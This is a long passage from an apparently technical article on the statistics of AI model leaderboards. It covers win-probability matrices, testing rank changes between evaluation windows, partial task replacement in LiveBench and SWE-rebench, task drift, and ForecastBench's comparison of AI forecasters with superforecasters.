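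If the number of tasks grew to 2,000 and the rates of success and disagreement stayed the same, the redraw probability for A over B would rise from 0.75 to 0.98, but A's task win rate would still be 0.51. The task win rate is the relevant measure for a user with one task to do, and by that measure A and B are almost interchangeable.

On pass-or-fail tasks, the model that wins more tasks always has the higher score. On tasks with graded scores, it may not, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), models play strategy games for chips, and the main ranking uses the average margin of victory. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.77 with a ranking by how often each model won.

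Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared ROCKET with another method, InceptionTime, on 108 datasets. ROCKET was more accurate on 58, less accurate on 43 and equal on seven, a win rate of 57% excluding ties. A Bayesian test gave a 77.7% probability that ROCKET was meaningfully better and a 17.3% probability that the difference was too small to matter. The ordinary significance test gave a p-value of 0.15, so the two methods would share a tie band.

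### The matrix for the five-model example

Each cell in this win-probability matrix is the share of 200-task redraws in which the model in the row scores above the model in the column, counting a tie as half a win:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.999 | >0.999 |
| B | 0.25 | – | 0.63 | 0.99 | >0.999 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.37 | – | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | 0.84 |
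| E | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.16 | – |

An operator can compute a win-probability matrix from the redraws used for rank intervals by counting how often each model beats each other model. For pairs with enough disagreements, Φ(z) gives nearly the same answer, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and z is the lead divided by its standard error. For example, if model A leads model B by 0.67 standard errors, A's win probability is about Φ(0.67), or 0.75.

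The matrix separates cases that Holm's correction treats alike. B ties with both C and D, but B beats C in 63% of redraws and D in 99%. A reader can reasonably choose between B and C on price, but has good reason to prefer B to D even though the evidence for that difference falls short of the corrected threshold. Each cell also depends only on the two models it compares, so new entrants don't change it.

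The same thing happens at the top of the leaderboard in *What Comes Next?* (2026), which ranks 32 systems that continue stories in several media. The leader is ahead of the second system by 0.0196 points, with a 95% interval from −0.0110 to 0.0504. The interval includes zero, so the order is unsettled, but it implies that the leader would beat the second system in about 89% of redraws.

Like rank intervals from ordinary redraws, these figures overstate how certain the order of closely matched models is. If A and B were equally good, one of them would still have a redraw probability of 0.75 or higher half the time, so a 0.75 for A is hardly any evidence that A is better. Readers who search a large matrix for extreme values will also find some by chance.

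### The SHROOM-Visions leaderboard

SHROOM-Visions 2026 was a competition to find hallucinations in AI models' answers about images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a leaderboard for each of four languages, based on 25,000 bootstrap samples. Each leaderboard lists every system's score, average rank, 95% rank interval and a probability labelled "P(> next)". In English, the leading system, TÜRKSAT, has a rank interval of 1 to 10 and a P(> next) of 0.45.

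The overview's appendix text defines this probability as the chance that a system outranks the one below it, but its table captions define it as the chance that the one below does better. The numbers fit the captions. In the English table, the entry "Testing" scores 0.196, the baseline below it scores 0.155, and the printed probability is 0.20. The higher-scoring entry should win most of the redraws, so 0.20 must be the baseline's chance of overtaking it.

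The values of 0.35 to 0.47 between leading systems are therefore chances of being overtaken, so the higher-placed system stays ahead in roughly 53% to 65% of redraws. The table's key is also reversed. It labels values of at least 0.95 as robust separation and values of 0.20 or less as possible inversions, but a lower chance of being overtaken means a more secure order.

In the Chinese table, WINNAR749 and the baseline below it have identical results, and the printed probability is 0.00. The calculation evidently counts a tie as a win for neither, so zero can mean either a certain lead or a perfect tie.

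The order may be more certain than the table suggests. The baseline marks nothing as a hallucination, so it scores 1 on answers without hallucinations and 0 on the rest. In Chinese it scores 0.255 on 1,210 answers, which should give a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.28. The printed interval is 0.15 to 0.37, about what redraws of only 60 answers would give. If the redraws were that small, the 0.35 chance that the second Chinese system overtakes the first would fall to about 0.04 with full-size redraws. Full-size redraws would somewhat understate the uncertainty, but the difference is large enough that an operator should always state the size of the redraws.

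### When the matrix is too large

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. The 32 systems in *What Comes Next?* make 496 pairs. A printed matrix of more than about ten models is probably too much for most readers.

One solution is to print only part of the matrix. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues released software that lets a researcher choose the rows and columns, for example to compare one new method with the five best existing ones. Each cell shows the average difference, the number of wins, ties and losses, and a p-value. SHROOM-Visions prints only one comparison per system, so a reader can't use it to compare the first system with the third.

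An operator can also list only the pairs whose order is uncertain. In *What Comes Next?*, the uncorrected 95% interval for the difference excludes zero for 476 of the 496 pairs, so a list of the other 20 would contain most of the useful information. The list is less helpful when the models are closely matched. It would have 241 pairs for the thirty SWE-bench Verified entries that Liu and colleagues tested.

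A leaderboard can use bands as the summary and provide the matrix for readers who need it. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), the report on a competition for models that analyse brain scans, puts performance bands in a main figure and the matrices of p-values in the appendix.

Another replacement is a chart with one bar per model, drawn so that overlap indicates a tie. Corotto explains how to calculate such bars in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*. Each bar's length is based on the standard error of the differences instead of the standard error of the score. In the five-model example, bars extending 4.2 points on either side of each score reproduce all ten results of Holm's correction. The bottom of A's bar, at 59.8%, is just above the top of D's, at 59.2%, so those two don't overlap, while the bars for C and D do.

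Five bars can replace ten tests here because every gap has nearly the same standard error. On a real leaderboard, two versions of one model may disagree on far fewer tasks than two unrelated models, so no single set of bars will be exact for every pair. The operator can use bars for the overview and test the close pairs separately.

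## Telling a real change from chance between two windows

Intervals, bands and win-probability matrices each describe a single window. On a live leaderboard, the next window arrives a month or two later, and two models may have swapped places. A reader then has to judge whether the two sets of results differ by more than two random samples of tasks usually would.

### Testing the change in a gap

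The test uses the gap between two models instead of their positions, because a position also depends on every other entry. For two model versions that have not changed, the steps are:

1. Compute the gap in window 1, task by task, with its standard error.
2. Do the same in window 2.
3. Subtract the first gap from the second to get the change.
4. Divide the change by its own standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

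If the windows share no tasks, luck in one is unrelated to luck in the other, so the variances add:

standard error of the change = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

In the five-model example, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 3.0 points in each window, so the change in the gap has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The gap must move by about 8.3 points for the change to be significant. If A leads B by 2 points in the first window, B would have to lead by more than 6.3 points in the second. If B leads by only 2 points, the models have swapped places, but the gap has moved by 4 points, which is less than one standard error of the change.

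Using gaps also cancels most of the difference in difficulty between the windows, unless one window is so easy or so hard that all its scores are close to 100% or 0%, which shrinks every gap.

Testing each window separately and comparing which results are significant is a mistake. Suppose A leads D by 9 points in one window, which is significant, and by 5 points in the next, which is not. The gap has moved by only 4 points, and chance alone moves it at least that far about a third of the time, so the two results are weak evidence that D has caught up.

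The test also misses most moderate changes. With 200 tasks in each window, it would detect a 5-point shift in the true gap between A and B only about 22% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the gap stayed the same.

Readers usually notice a swap first and test it afterwards, so they are in effect picking the most striking of many pairs. With Holm's correction over all ten pairs in the example, the largest change has to reach 11.9 points to be significant, instead of 8.3.

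### When some tasks stay

Many operators replace only part of the task set. Suppose each edition has n tasks and the operator keeps a share f of them for the next one. Let σ² be the variance of the task-by-task differences between two models. The gap in each edition is a weighted average:

old gap = f × (gap on kept tasks) + (1 − f) × (gap on removed tasks)

new gap = f × (gap on kept tasks) + (1 − f) × (gap on new tasks)

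If the operator reuses the stored results for the kept tasks, that part is identical in both lines and cancels:

change = (1 − f) × (gap on new tasks − gap on removed tasks)

Both gaps in the bracket come from (1 − f)n tasks, so each has a variance of σ²/((1 − f)n), and their difference has twice that. Multiplying by (1 − f)² gives

variance of the change = 2(1 − f)σ²/n

With no overlap this is 2σ²/n, as before. With complete overlap it is zero, since the two editions are then the same.

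The table applies the formula to A and B, with 200 tasks per edition. The last two columns assume that A is truly 2 points better.

| Share of tasks kept | Standard error of the change | Change needed in the published gap | Difference needed between new and removed tasks | A and B swap at an update | B leads in any one edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 38% | 25% |
| Half | 3.0 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 26% | 25% |
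| Five-sixths | 1.7 | 3.4 | 20.4 | 15% | 25% |

Overlap makes the leaderboard look much more stable. When the operator keeps five-sixths of the tasks, A and B swap places less than half as often as when it replaces them all. But the order is no more accurate, because each edition still has only 200 tasks. B leads in about three of twelve editions on average, whatever share of tasks the operator keeps.

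Overlap makes wrong orders last longer. If B is ahead by luck in one edition, it has a 71% chance of staying ahead in the next when five-sixths of the tasks remain, compared with 25% when none do. A reader who sees B on top for three months in a row could easily treat that as three separate pieces of evidence, though most of the evidence is repeated.

Overlap also hides real changes. When the operator replaces a sixth of the tasks, a 3.4-point move in the published gap is significant, but to produce a move that size, the gap on the 33 new tasks has to differ from the gap on the 33 they replaced by more than 20 points. An operator who wants to know whether new tasks favour different models should compare the new tasks with the removed ones directly. This gives the same test result but also shows the size of the shift.

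The formula applies only if the operator reuses old results. If the operator reruns the models on the kept tasks, run noise no longer cancels on those tasks. Suppose two runs of the same model give different results on 11.5% of tasks, as in the earlier calculation. With one run per edition and five-sixths of the tasks kept, rerunning raises the standard error of the change from 1.7 points to 3.5. It would be 3.4 points even if every task were kept.

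### LiveBench's updates

LiveBench is the best-documented case of partial replacement. In 2024 White and colleagues planned to replace an average of one-sixth of the questions in each monthly update, replacing the whole benchmark in about six months. They budgeted for testing at most 50 models on 200 of the roughly 1,000 questions each month, which is affordable because the models don't have to answer the kept questions again.

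The first update added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000. The second replaced 132 questions, all in mathematics. White and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive editions and take this as a sign that the rankings stayed consistent.

That figure is weak evidence that the order is right. Each pair of editions shared about 87% or more of their questions, so most of the luck in one carried over to the next. The second update could change a model's overall score only through its mathematics average, which counted for a sixth of the total. The models also ranged from very small to very large, so they would keep roughly the same order on almost any questions.

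Many neighbouring models can swap places even when the correlation is this high. In a table of 40 models, 15 separate pairs of neighbours can swap and Spearman's rank correlation will still be above 0.997.

The operators choose which questions to replace mainly by age and by how easy they have become. This breaks an assumption in the formula, which treats the removed and new tasks as equally informative. Nearly every strong model solves an easy task, so easy tasks add little to the gaps between strong models, while the harder replacements may add a lot. In that case the operator should measure the variance separately on the removed tasks (σ_O²) and on the new ones (σ_N²):

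variance of the change = (1 − f)(σ_O² + σ_N²)/n

The average score of models present throughout the first two updates fell by about 1.2%, but a fall shared by all the models doesn't change their ranking.

LiveBench may now replace more of its questions than it planned to in 2024. According to Faisal, the second version refreshes its question set with every release, but the article gives no figure for how many questions stay. That number affects how to interpret changes between the November 2026 edition and the next one. In November, Gemini 4 Neon led GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.5 points. Losing that lead could be well within chance if all the questions were replaced, but fairly surprising if only one in six were.

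### How much reordering chance produces

An operator can also work out how many pairs should swap between two windows if nothing real has changed. Let p be the probability that the first model of a pair finishes ahead in any one window. The pair changes order if that model leads in window 1 and trails in window 2, or the other way round. With no shared tasks, each of these has a probability of p(1 − p), so

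expected number of reversed pairs = the sum over all pairs of 2p(1 − p)

The win-probability matrix already contains the values of p. In the five-model example, B and C contribute 0.47 to the expected number of pairs that change places, A and B contribute 0.38, and A and C and D and E contribute 0.27 each. The other six pairs together add less than 0.1. The total is about 1.4 of the ten pairs, so a reader should expect one or two pairs to change places by chance in an update. If the operator keeps five-sixths of the tasks, the expected number falls to about 0.6.

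Closely matched models change order far more. In SWE-rebench's February window, the ten entries from 13th to 22nd place were within 2.1 points of one another, and the gap between any two of them probably has a standard error of about 4 points. If the same models were tested on 57 new tasks under the same rules, about 20 of their 45 pairs would change order. If ten models were equally good, each would move an average of 3.3 places within the group from one window to the next.

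These figures treat the observed gaps as the true ones. The next result is harder to predict for a reader who has seen only one window. A's observed lead of 2 points over B has a standard error of about 3.0 points, and so does the gap in the next window. The combined standard error is 4.2 points, so the chance that A leads again is Φ(2/4.2), or about 0.68. The chance would be 0.75 if A were known to be exactly 2 points better. It is 0.61 with the prior from the previous section, under which small gaps are more likely than large ones.

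The same idea extends to the whole leaderboard. The operator pools the tasks from both windows, splits them at random into two new windows of the original sizes, ranks the models on each, and counts the pairs of models whose order differs between them. Repeating this several thousand times shows how many reversals chance produces. If fewer than 5% of the random splits reverse at least as many pairs as the real windows did, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each task keeps all the models' results when it moves, so the test accounts for models that succeed and fail together. It works only for models that attempted every task in both windows under the same rules.

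### The Kimi reversal on SWE-rebench

In January 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 on SWE-rebench by 43.8% to 37.9%, a lead the operators called substantial. By February, it trailed slightly, 57.4% to 58.5%.

The January gap of 5.9 points was small compared with its error. The two scores match 105 and 91 successes in 240 attempts, which fits AI-Radar's count of 48 tasks for that window if each task was run five times. The gap is therefore 14 successes, or just under three tasks per run.

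The published scores don't show which tasks each model solved, so the standard error of the gap has to be estimated. If the two models were like those in the five-model example, disagreeing on 18% of tasks in single runs and varying as much from run to run, the standard error would be 4.3 points for five-run averages on 48 tasks. Wang's rule of thumb, that a single-run gap is about as noisy as a single score, gives about 5 points after the same adjustment for averaging five runs. By these estimates, the January lead was 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the evidence was too weak to call the lead substantial.

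The true error may have been even larger. In February, K2 Thinking had the highest run-to-run error in the table, with an SEM of 2.76 points compared with 0.66 for K2.5. If its scores varied as much between runs in January, more of its lead was due to chance than the estimate allows for.

The evidence for a reversal is no stronger. The gap moved by 7.0 points, from 5.9 in favour of K2 Thinking to 1.1 in favour of K2.5. The gap's standard error was 4.3 to 5 points in January and 3.9 to 4.6 in February, so the change has a standard error of about 6 to 7 points. Chance would produce a move that large roughly one time in four. Neither month's order is strong evidence of which model is better.

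Even a much larger move would have been hard to interpret, because the test assumes that the operator measured both windows the same way, and SWE-rebench changed its rules in February.

It isn't clear which of the two models the new rules should have helped more. Removing the 80-step limit should have helped K2 Thinking more, because it used 3.4 million tokens per problem in February, compared with 1.5 million for K2.5, and a model that works at such length is more likely to reach the limit. But K2.5 gained 20.6 points and K2 Thinking gained 13.6. The changes to the prompt and to the information about function names may have favoured K2.5, the February tasks may have suited it better, or it may have gained more by chance.

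The operators could find out by rerunning the January tasks under the new rules, after writing function descriptions for the tasks that need them. At February's average costs of $0.62 and $0.21 per problem, five new runs of both models on all 48 tasks would cost about $200. The change in the gap would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the reruns would detect a rule effect as large as the whole 7-point move more often than not.

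### When the tasks themselves drift

Some changes in rank are not due to chance. A new window can contain different kinds of tasks from the old one, and if that difference lasts, the new order does too.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied how well a fixed model's score on old tasks predicts its score on newer ones. One of their datasets is LiveCodeBench, a live leaderboard of programming problems, with results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. They used each model's score in one month as the prediction for a later month. With related models grouped into 20 families, the average error was 8.2 points for predictions one month ahead and 18.7 points for predictions twelve months ahead.

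The one-month error is about what chance alone would produce. An average month has 44 problems, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 7 to 7.5 points. Two such months would typically differ by about 8 points even if their problems were of the same kind. But the difference expected from chance doesn't grow with the time between the months, so chance can't explain the rise to 18.7 points. The problems must have changed in a way that affected the scores.

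Thomas and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they cut every month to 32 problems, the twelve-month error was still 8 points larger than the one-month error, so months with few problems weren't the cause. They also tested for contamination, because some of the problems are older than some models' training data. They predicted the next month from either the latest month alone or the average of all earlier months. Using the latest month gave a 45% smaller error overall, and still gave a 39% smaller error when they used only problems newer than each model's training data.

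These are errors in scores, but leaderboard readers care about order. If harder problems lower every model's score equally, the order doesn't change. On a separate collection of 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues split each error into a part shared by all 19 models they tested and a part specific to each model. Only the model-specific part can change the order. The table shows how much smaller the prediction error was than when using the average of the whole history. Chronos-2 is an AI model trained to forecast time series.

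| Prediction based on | Next year, full error | Next year, shared part removed | Next month, full error | Next month, shared part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest period alone | 35.1% | 25.5% | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 37.1% | 23.0% | 38.2% | 23.3% |

From year to year, recent results were clearly better for comparing models. From month to month, nearly all the advantage of the latest month came from score changes shared by all models. The latest month's scores were closer to the next month's than the whole history's were, but Thomas and colleagues did worse at picking the best model when they used the latest month alone, because a single month is too noisy for ranking.

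The clearest case of a lasting change in order comes from a task in which models assign research papers to one of 172 subject categories from the title alone. For every year from 2012 to 2022, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average score over all earlier years, but in ten of those eleven years the thinking version of Qwen3 32B scored highest for that year. The dataset has more than two million papers dated 2007 to 2022, or well over 100,000 per year on average, so the standard error of a yearly gap between two models is a fraction of a point. Task-sampling noise therefore can't explain a reversal that lasted this long.

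This was the worst failure of its kind that Thomas and colleagues found, so it isn't typical. They also tested only fixed models on dated material, much of it older than the models, so the reversal means only that the newer titles suited Qwen3 better. Across the 12 datasets, methods that gave more weight to recent years roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than 2 points worse than the best.

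A reader usually can't tell from two windows whether a swap is drift or luck. A third window helps because, if its tasks are all new, luck in the second doesn't carry over. If A's lead over B moves from +4 points to −5 and then back to +3, the swap was probably luck. If the lead stays near −5 for several windows, the tasks have probably changed. The third window is also a fairer test than the second because the reader didn't choose the pair based on its result in the third.

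### Making windows easier to compare

An operator can run the models on the same set of anchor tasks in every window. If the gap between two models changes on the anchors, the new tasks can't be the reason, so the operator should look for a change in the rules, the agent software or the model served under a given name. A small anchor set gives an imprecise estimate of that change, with a standard error of about 3.4 points for 40 anchors and five runs per model in each window. Forecasting leaderboards use a related method, difficulty adjustment, to compare models that answered different questions.

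The main drawback of anchor questions is contamination. Old anchor questions are safe for comparing old models with one another but riskier for each new model, which may have been trained on them. An operator can keep them private, but then outsiders can't check them. White and colleagues keep only the newest questions private and publish them after a month.

Re-running old models on each new window keeps the fixed pairs that the test needs, but it is expensive. In SWE-rebench's February data, one attempt by each of the 34 scored entries cost about $23.60 per problem in total, so five runs on 57 tasks would cost about $6,700. Agent tasks can cost much more per model. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost $9.85 per successful task on LiveBench.

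Operators therefore retire old models. White and colleagues limit LiveBench to the best or most popular 40 to 50 and keep about two versions from each family. On SWE-rebench, 63 of the 97 rows have no score for February. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash Preview led the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview there by 57.6% to 56.5%. That order was surprising enough to recheck, but the February table has a score only for Flash, so we can't tell whether it lasted. An operator who can't re-run everything could keep a few reference models permanently. Open-weight models are the safest choice because a developer can't withdraw copies the operator has already downloaded.

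Pooling windows reduces chance variation. If an operator combines four separate windows of 200 tasks, the standard error of a gap falls from 3.0 points to 1.5. The operator must count each task only once, even if it appears in three overlapping editions. However, old tasks may no longer represent current work, and some may predate the newest models.

Suppose the true gap between A and B has moved by b points since the last window. Estimating the current gap from the new window alone gives an average squared error of 3.0², or 9. Averaging the two windows gives 4.5 from chance plus b²/4 from the outdated half, so pooling is more accurate when b is below 4.2 points. But the test for a change needs a move of 8.3 points, so an operator who pools until the test detects a change will often pool for too long.

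Weighting recent windows more heavily is a compromise. The simplest version updates a running score with each window:

new running score = w × latest window's score + (1 − w) × old running score

With w = 0.5, the latest window counts for half, the one before for a quarter, and so on. After several windows, the gap has the same standard error as if the operator had pooled three windows equally, which is 1.7 points in the example. On the datasets with monthly results, Thomas and colleagues found that this kind of smoothing predicted the next month with an average error of 1.37 points, against 1.74 for the latest month alone and 2.16 for the whole history. On LiveCodeBench, where scores drifted much faster, the latest month alone did slightly better, with an error of 8.5 points against 9.1 for smoothing.

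With weighting, however, a real change takes several windows to show fully. A model that entered last month also has no earlier scores to average, so its running score is noisier than its rivals'. If two models have different histories, the operator should compare them only on the windows they share, or the gap between their scores will partly reflect differences between the tasks. The operator also has to choose w before seeing the results, because a different weight can change which of two closely matched models ranks first.

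## Leaderboards scored on future events

On a forecasting leaderboard, two models can swap places long after both made their last forecast, because the outcomes become known over weeks and months. Models that join at different times also answer different questions. Related events tend to turn out the same way, so a hundred outcomes may carry much less information than a hundred unrelated coding tasks.

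*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the leaderboard that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. The institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and Wikipedia. The institute updates the scores every night. Each night's table uses nearly all the same outcomes as the one before, so a stable order is weak evidence that the ranking is reliable, as it is with LiveBench's updates.

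### Luck in the outcomes

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which for one question is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening. Model X always says 50% and model Y always says 60%, so X is better by an average of (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 per question. But on any one question, Y scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while X scores 0.25 either way. After 100 independent questions, the standard error of the gap is 0.01, as large as the gap itself, and Y is ahead about one time in six. The gap reaches two standard errors only after 400 questions.

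*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives δ/√N as an upper limit on the standard error of the gap between two forecasters' average Brier scores, where δ is the typical difference between their probabilities and N is the number of questions. For a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, a gap therefore has to exceed about 0.02 to be convincing. Its author had won a forecasting tournament by 0.002, and concludes that the tournament's top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked confidently only to within 3 to 5 places either way.

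The limit assumes independent events. Suppose 50 of the questions are about whether share prices will rise, and X gives each a 55% chance of rising while Y gives each 45%. Each rise then favours X by 0.1, and each fall favours Y by the same amount. If the shares moved independently, the average gap would have a standard error of 0.014. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.056, four times as large, because one good month for the stock market would decide most of the questions.

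A ForecastBench dataset question can resolve on up to eight different dates, which gives several closely related outcomes. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) compared forecasting systems on 400 ForecastBench questions, of which the 200 dataset questions produced 591 outcomes. For some comparisons, the bootstrap resampled single outcomes as if the 591 were independent. If the score gaps between two systems had a correlation of 0.5 across the dates of one question, the true standard error for dataset questions would be about 1.4 times the bootstrap estimate. For other comparisons, Murphy resampled whole questions, which is safer but still doesn't account for events that affect many questions, such as a stock market crash.

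### Comparing entrants that answered different questions

A model's score can depend far more on which questions it answers than on which model it is. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in models' Brier scores on single questions to the question and 0.5% to the model. Murphy's equivalent figure for questions is 62%. On plain Brier scores, a mediocre model with easy questions will therefore beat a good one with hard questions.

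The institute used plain scores at first, when everyone answered the same questions. In 2025 it switched to a difficulty-adjusted score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe as a way to compare any two forecasters, even if they have no questions in common:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question

On a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster did better than the market. Here is an example with two questions, each answered by one model:

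| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price on the due date | 95% | 40% |
| Outcome | Happened | Happened |
| Difficulty | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.60² = 0.36 |
| Forecast | X says 90% | Y says 50% |
| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Adjusted score | +0.0075 | −0.11 |

X has by far the better plain score, but Y has the better adjusted score because question 2 surprised the market.

To return to a familiar scale, the institute adds the average difficulty of all questions (0.181 here) to every score and converts the result to the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. X gets 56.6 and Y gets 73.3.

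The adjustment corrects for differences in question difficulty but not for luck. If the event in question 2 had not happened, Y's adjusted score would have been +0.09. If the market prices were exactly right, Y would be expected to do worse than the market by 0.01 and X by only 0.0025, so X would be the better forecaster even though it finished behind Y.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster's level and a question's difficulty. Suppose model Z answered two questions and scored 0.05 and 0.30, so the second was harder by 0.25. If X scored 0.04 on the first question and Y scored 0.27 on the second, Y is 0.02 better after adjusting for difficulty. That estimate includes the noise in Z's two scores as well as in X's and Y's. If the noise in each score is equal and independent, the estimate has twice the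 variance of a comparison on a shared question. Real leaderboards have many models that answered both questions, which averages out some of the extra noise.

Murphy's results show how much the choice of intermediary can matter. xAI's Grok 4.20 answered only the October 2025 batch and had a Brier Index of 70.5, while Foresight-32B answered only the November batch and had 69.3. Grok leads by 1.2 points on these unadjusted scores. Murphy's own system answered both batches and beat Grok by 1.4 points and Foresight by 5.6, which implies that Grok was better than Foresight by 4.2. A simple baseline using market prices and historical frequencies also answered both batches. It trailed Grok by 1.4 points and led Foresight by 1.5, which implies a gap of 2.9.

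On average, the adjustment still makes rankings much more accurate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) cites a simulation from the institute's methodology document in which rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Two other relative scores had correlations of 0.81 and 0.78. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.91 means about 13% of pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.64 means about 27%.

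### The 50-day wait

The institute waits 50 days before adding a new model to its main leaderboard, which is long enough for a rough ranking, though an exact position at that stage means little. Dominus reports that, in the stability analysis behind this rule, rankings on market questions have levelled off by then at correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. By the same bell-curve conversion, 14% to 20% of pairs would still be in a different order. The analysis also found that the top quarter keeps about 70% of its members. The leaderboard had 273 entries in August 2026, so about 20 of the 68 in the top quarter would drop out of it.

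Early outcomes can also be a biased sample. Before its 2030 deadline, the question about Mars can only resolve as yes. A forecaster who gives higher probabilities than the market gains on questions like this that resolve early, and takes the losses on the rest later. The difficulty adjustment doesn't correct this, because it measures forecasts against the same market price.

New models appear sooner on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and includes a model once 225 of them have resolved, usually after about ten days. The institute's stability analysis suggests that these early results are robust, but the same news and market movements can affect outcomes from the same ten days.

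### The parity announcement of July 2026

ForecastBench also ranks superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered questions on 21 July 2024, and the leaderboard uses their median forecast. In 2025 they led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

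In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and it also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so by name. (An anonymous entry had ranked above them too.)

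The institute gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, so chance could easily explain the gap. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind range from 0.14 to 0.16. These p-values apply to the claim about overall accuracy, not to the ranking on market questions.

The evidence for Cassi's lead on market questions is about as weak. By 11 August, Cassi had an adjusted score of −0.0220 and the superforecasters had −0.0173, according to Dominus. Dominus's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each score. Cassi and the superforecasters answered entirely different questions, so pairing cannot reduce the standard error of the 0.0047 gap, which is 0.012. That gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.35. On the Brier Index, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6, with a 95% interval for the lead of about −4 to +6 points.

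Even this interval is probably too narrow. The human score rests on 57 resolved market questions, all from one round, so a single large event could have affected several of them. One more resolved question could also move the score noticeably. Adding one on which the superforecasters said 30% and the market said 50% would change their adjusted score to −0.0198 if the event didn't happen and −0.0129 if it did, a difference larger than Cassi's lead.

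The announcement lists most of these problems among its caveats and says that the results are more consistent with parity than with outperformance. A high p-value doesn't establish parity, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on questions like these. The ForecastBench results show AI systems in the same range as the superforecasters but don't show which are better.

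### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to such comparisons in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. It pointed out that the comparison between people and AI is extrapolated, because they were never given the same questions. It also noted that the preliminary leaderboard leaves out market questions, on which the superforecasters then led the nearest AI system 80.3 to 75.8.

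Good Judgment replied to the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint, as Dominus summarises it, was that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of human performance from 2024. This could bias the result in either direction. The adjusted score measures superforecasters against the markets of 2024 and AI systems against those of 2026, so it favours the humans if markets have since become more accurate and harder to beat. But superforecasters may also have improved, perhaps by using AI tools, in which case the old snapshot favours the AI systems.

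Good Judgment also brought up the institute's own 2025 finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. The correlation is not direct evidence about Cassi, but it raises the question of how much any model adds to the market price.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old forecasts. Good Judgment expects the new round only to "reset the clock" if the humans again forecast once while AI systems keep entering. It would be better for humans and AI systems to answer the same questions in every round, which would also allow paired comparisons.

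### Does anyone beat the market price?

Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. To correct for so many tests, Dominus limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

This test uses adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, which would be easier to beat. The price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767. A model that copied it would get an index of about 70.9, compared with 72.3 for the due-date price. Without accounting for noise, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than the older price, and 239 scored no higher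 than the newer one.

The absence of winners also depends on how the correction treats the losers. This type of correction becomes more lenient as the number of findings grows. Dominus tested separately for entries that were better and worse than the market, so the 442 losers didn't loosen the threshold for winners. A single two-sided test would probably have counted both Cassi and the superforecasters as beating the market. Separate tests make more sense here, because hundreds of clear losers are no reason to believe that a particular entry is a winner.

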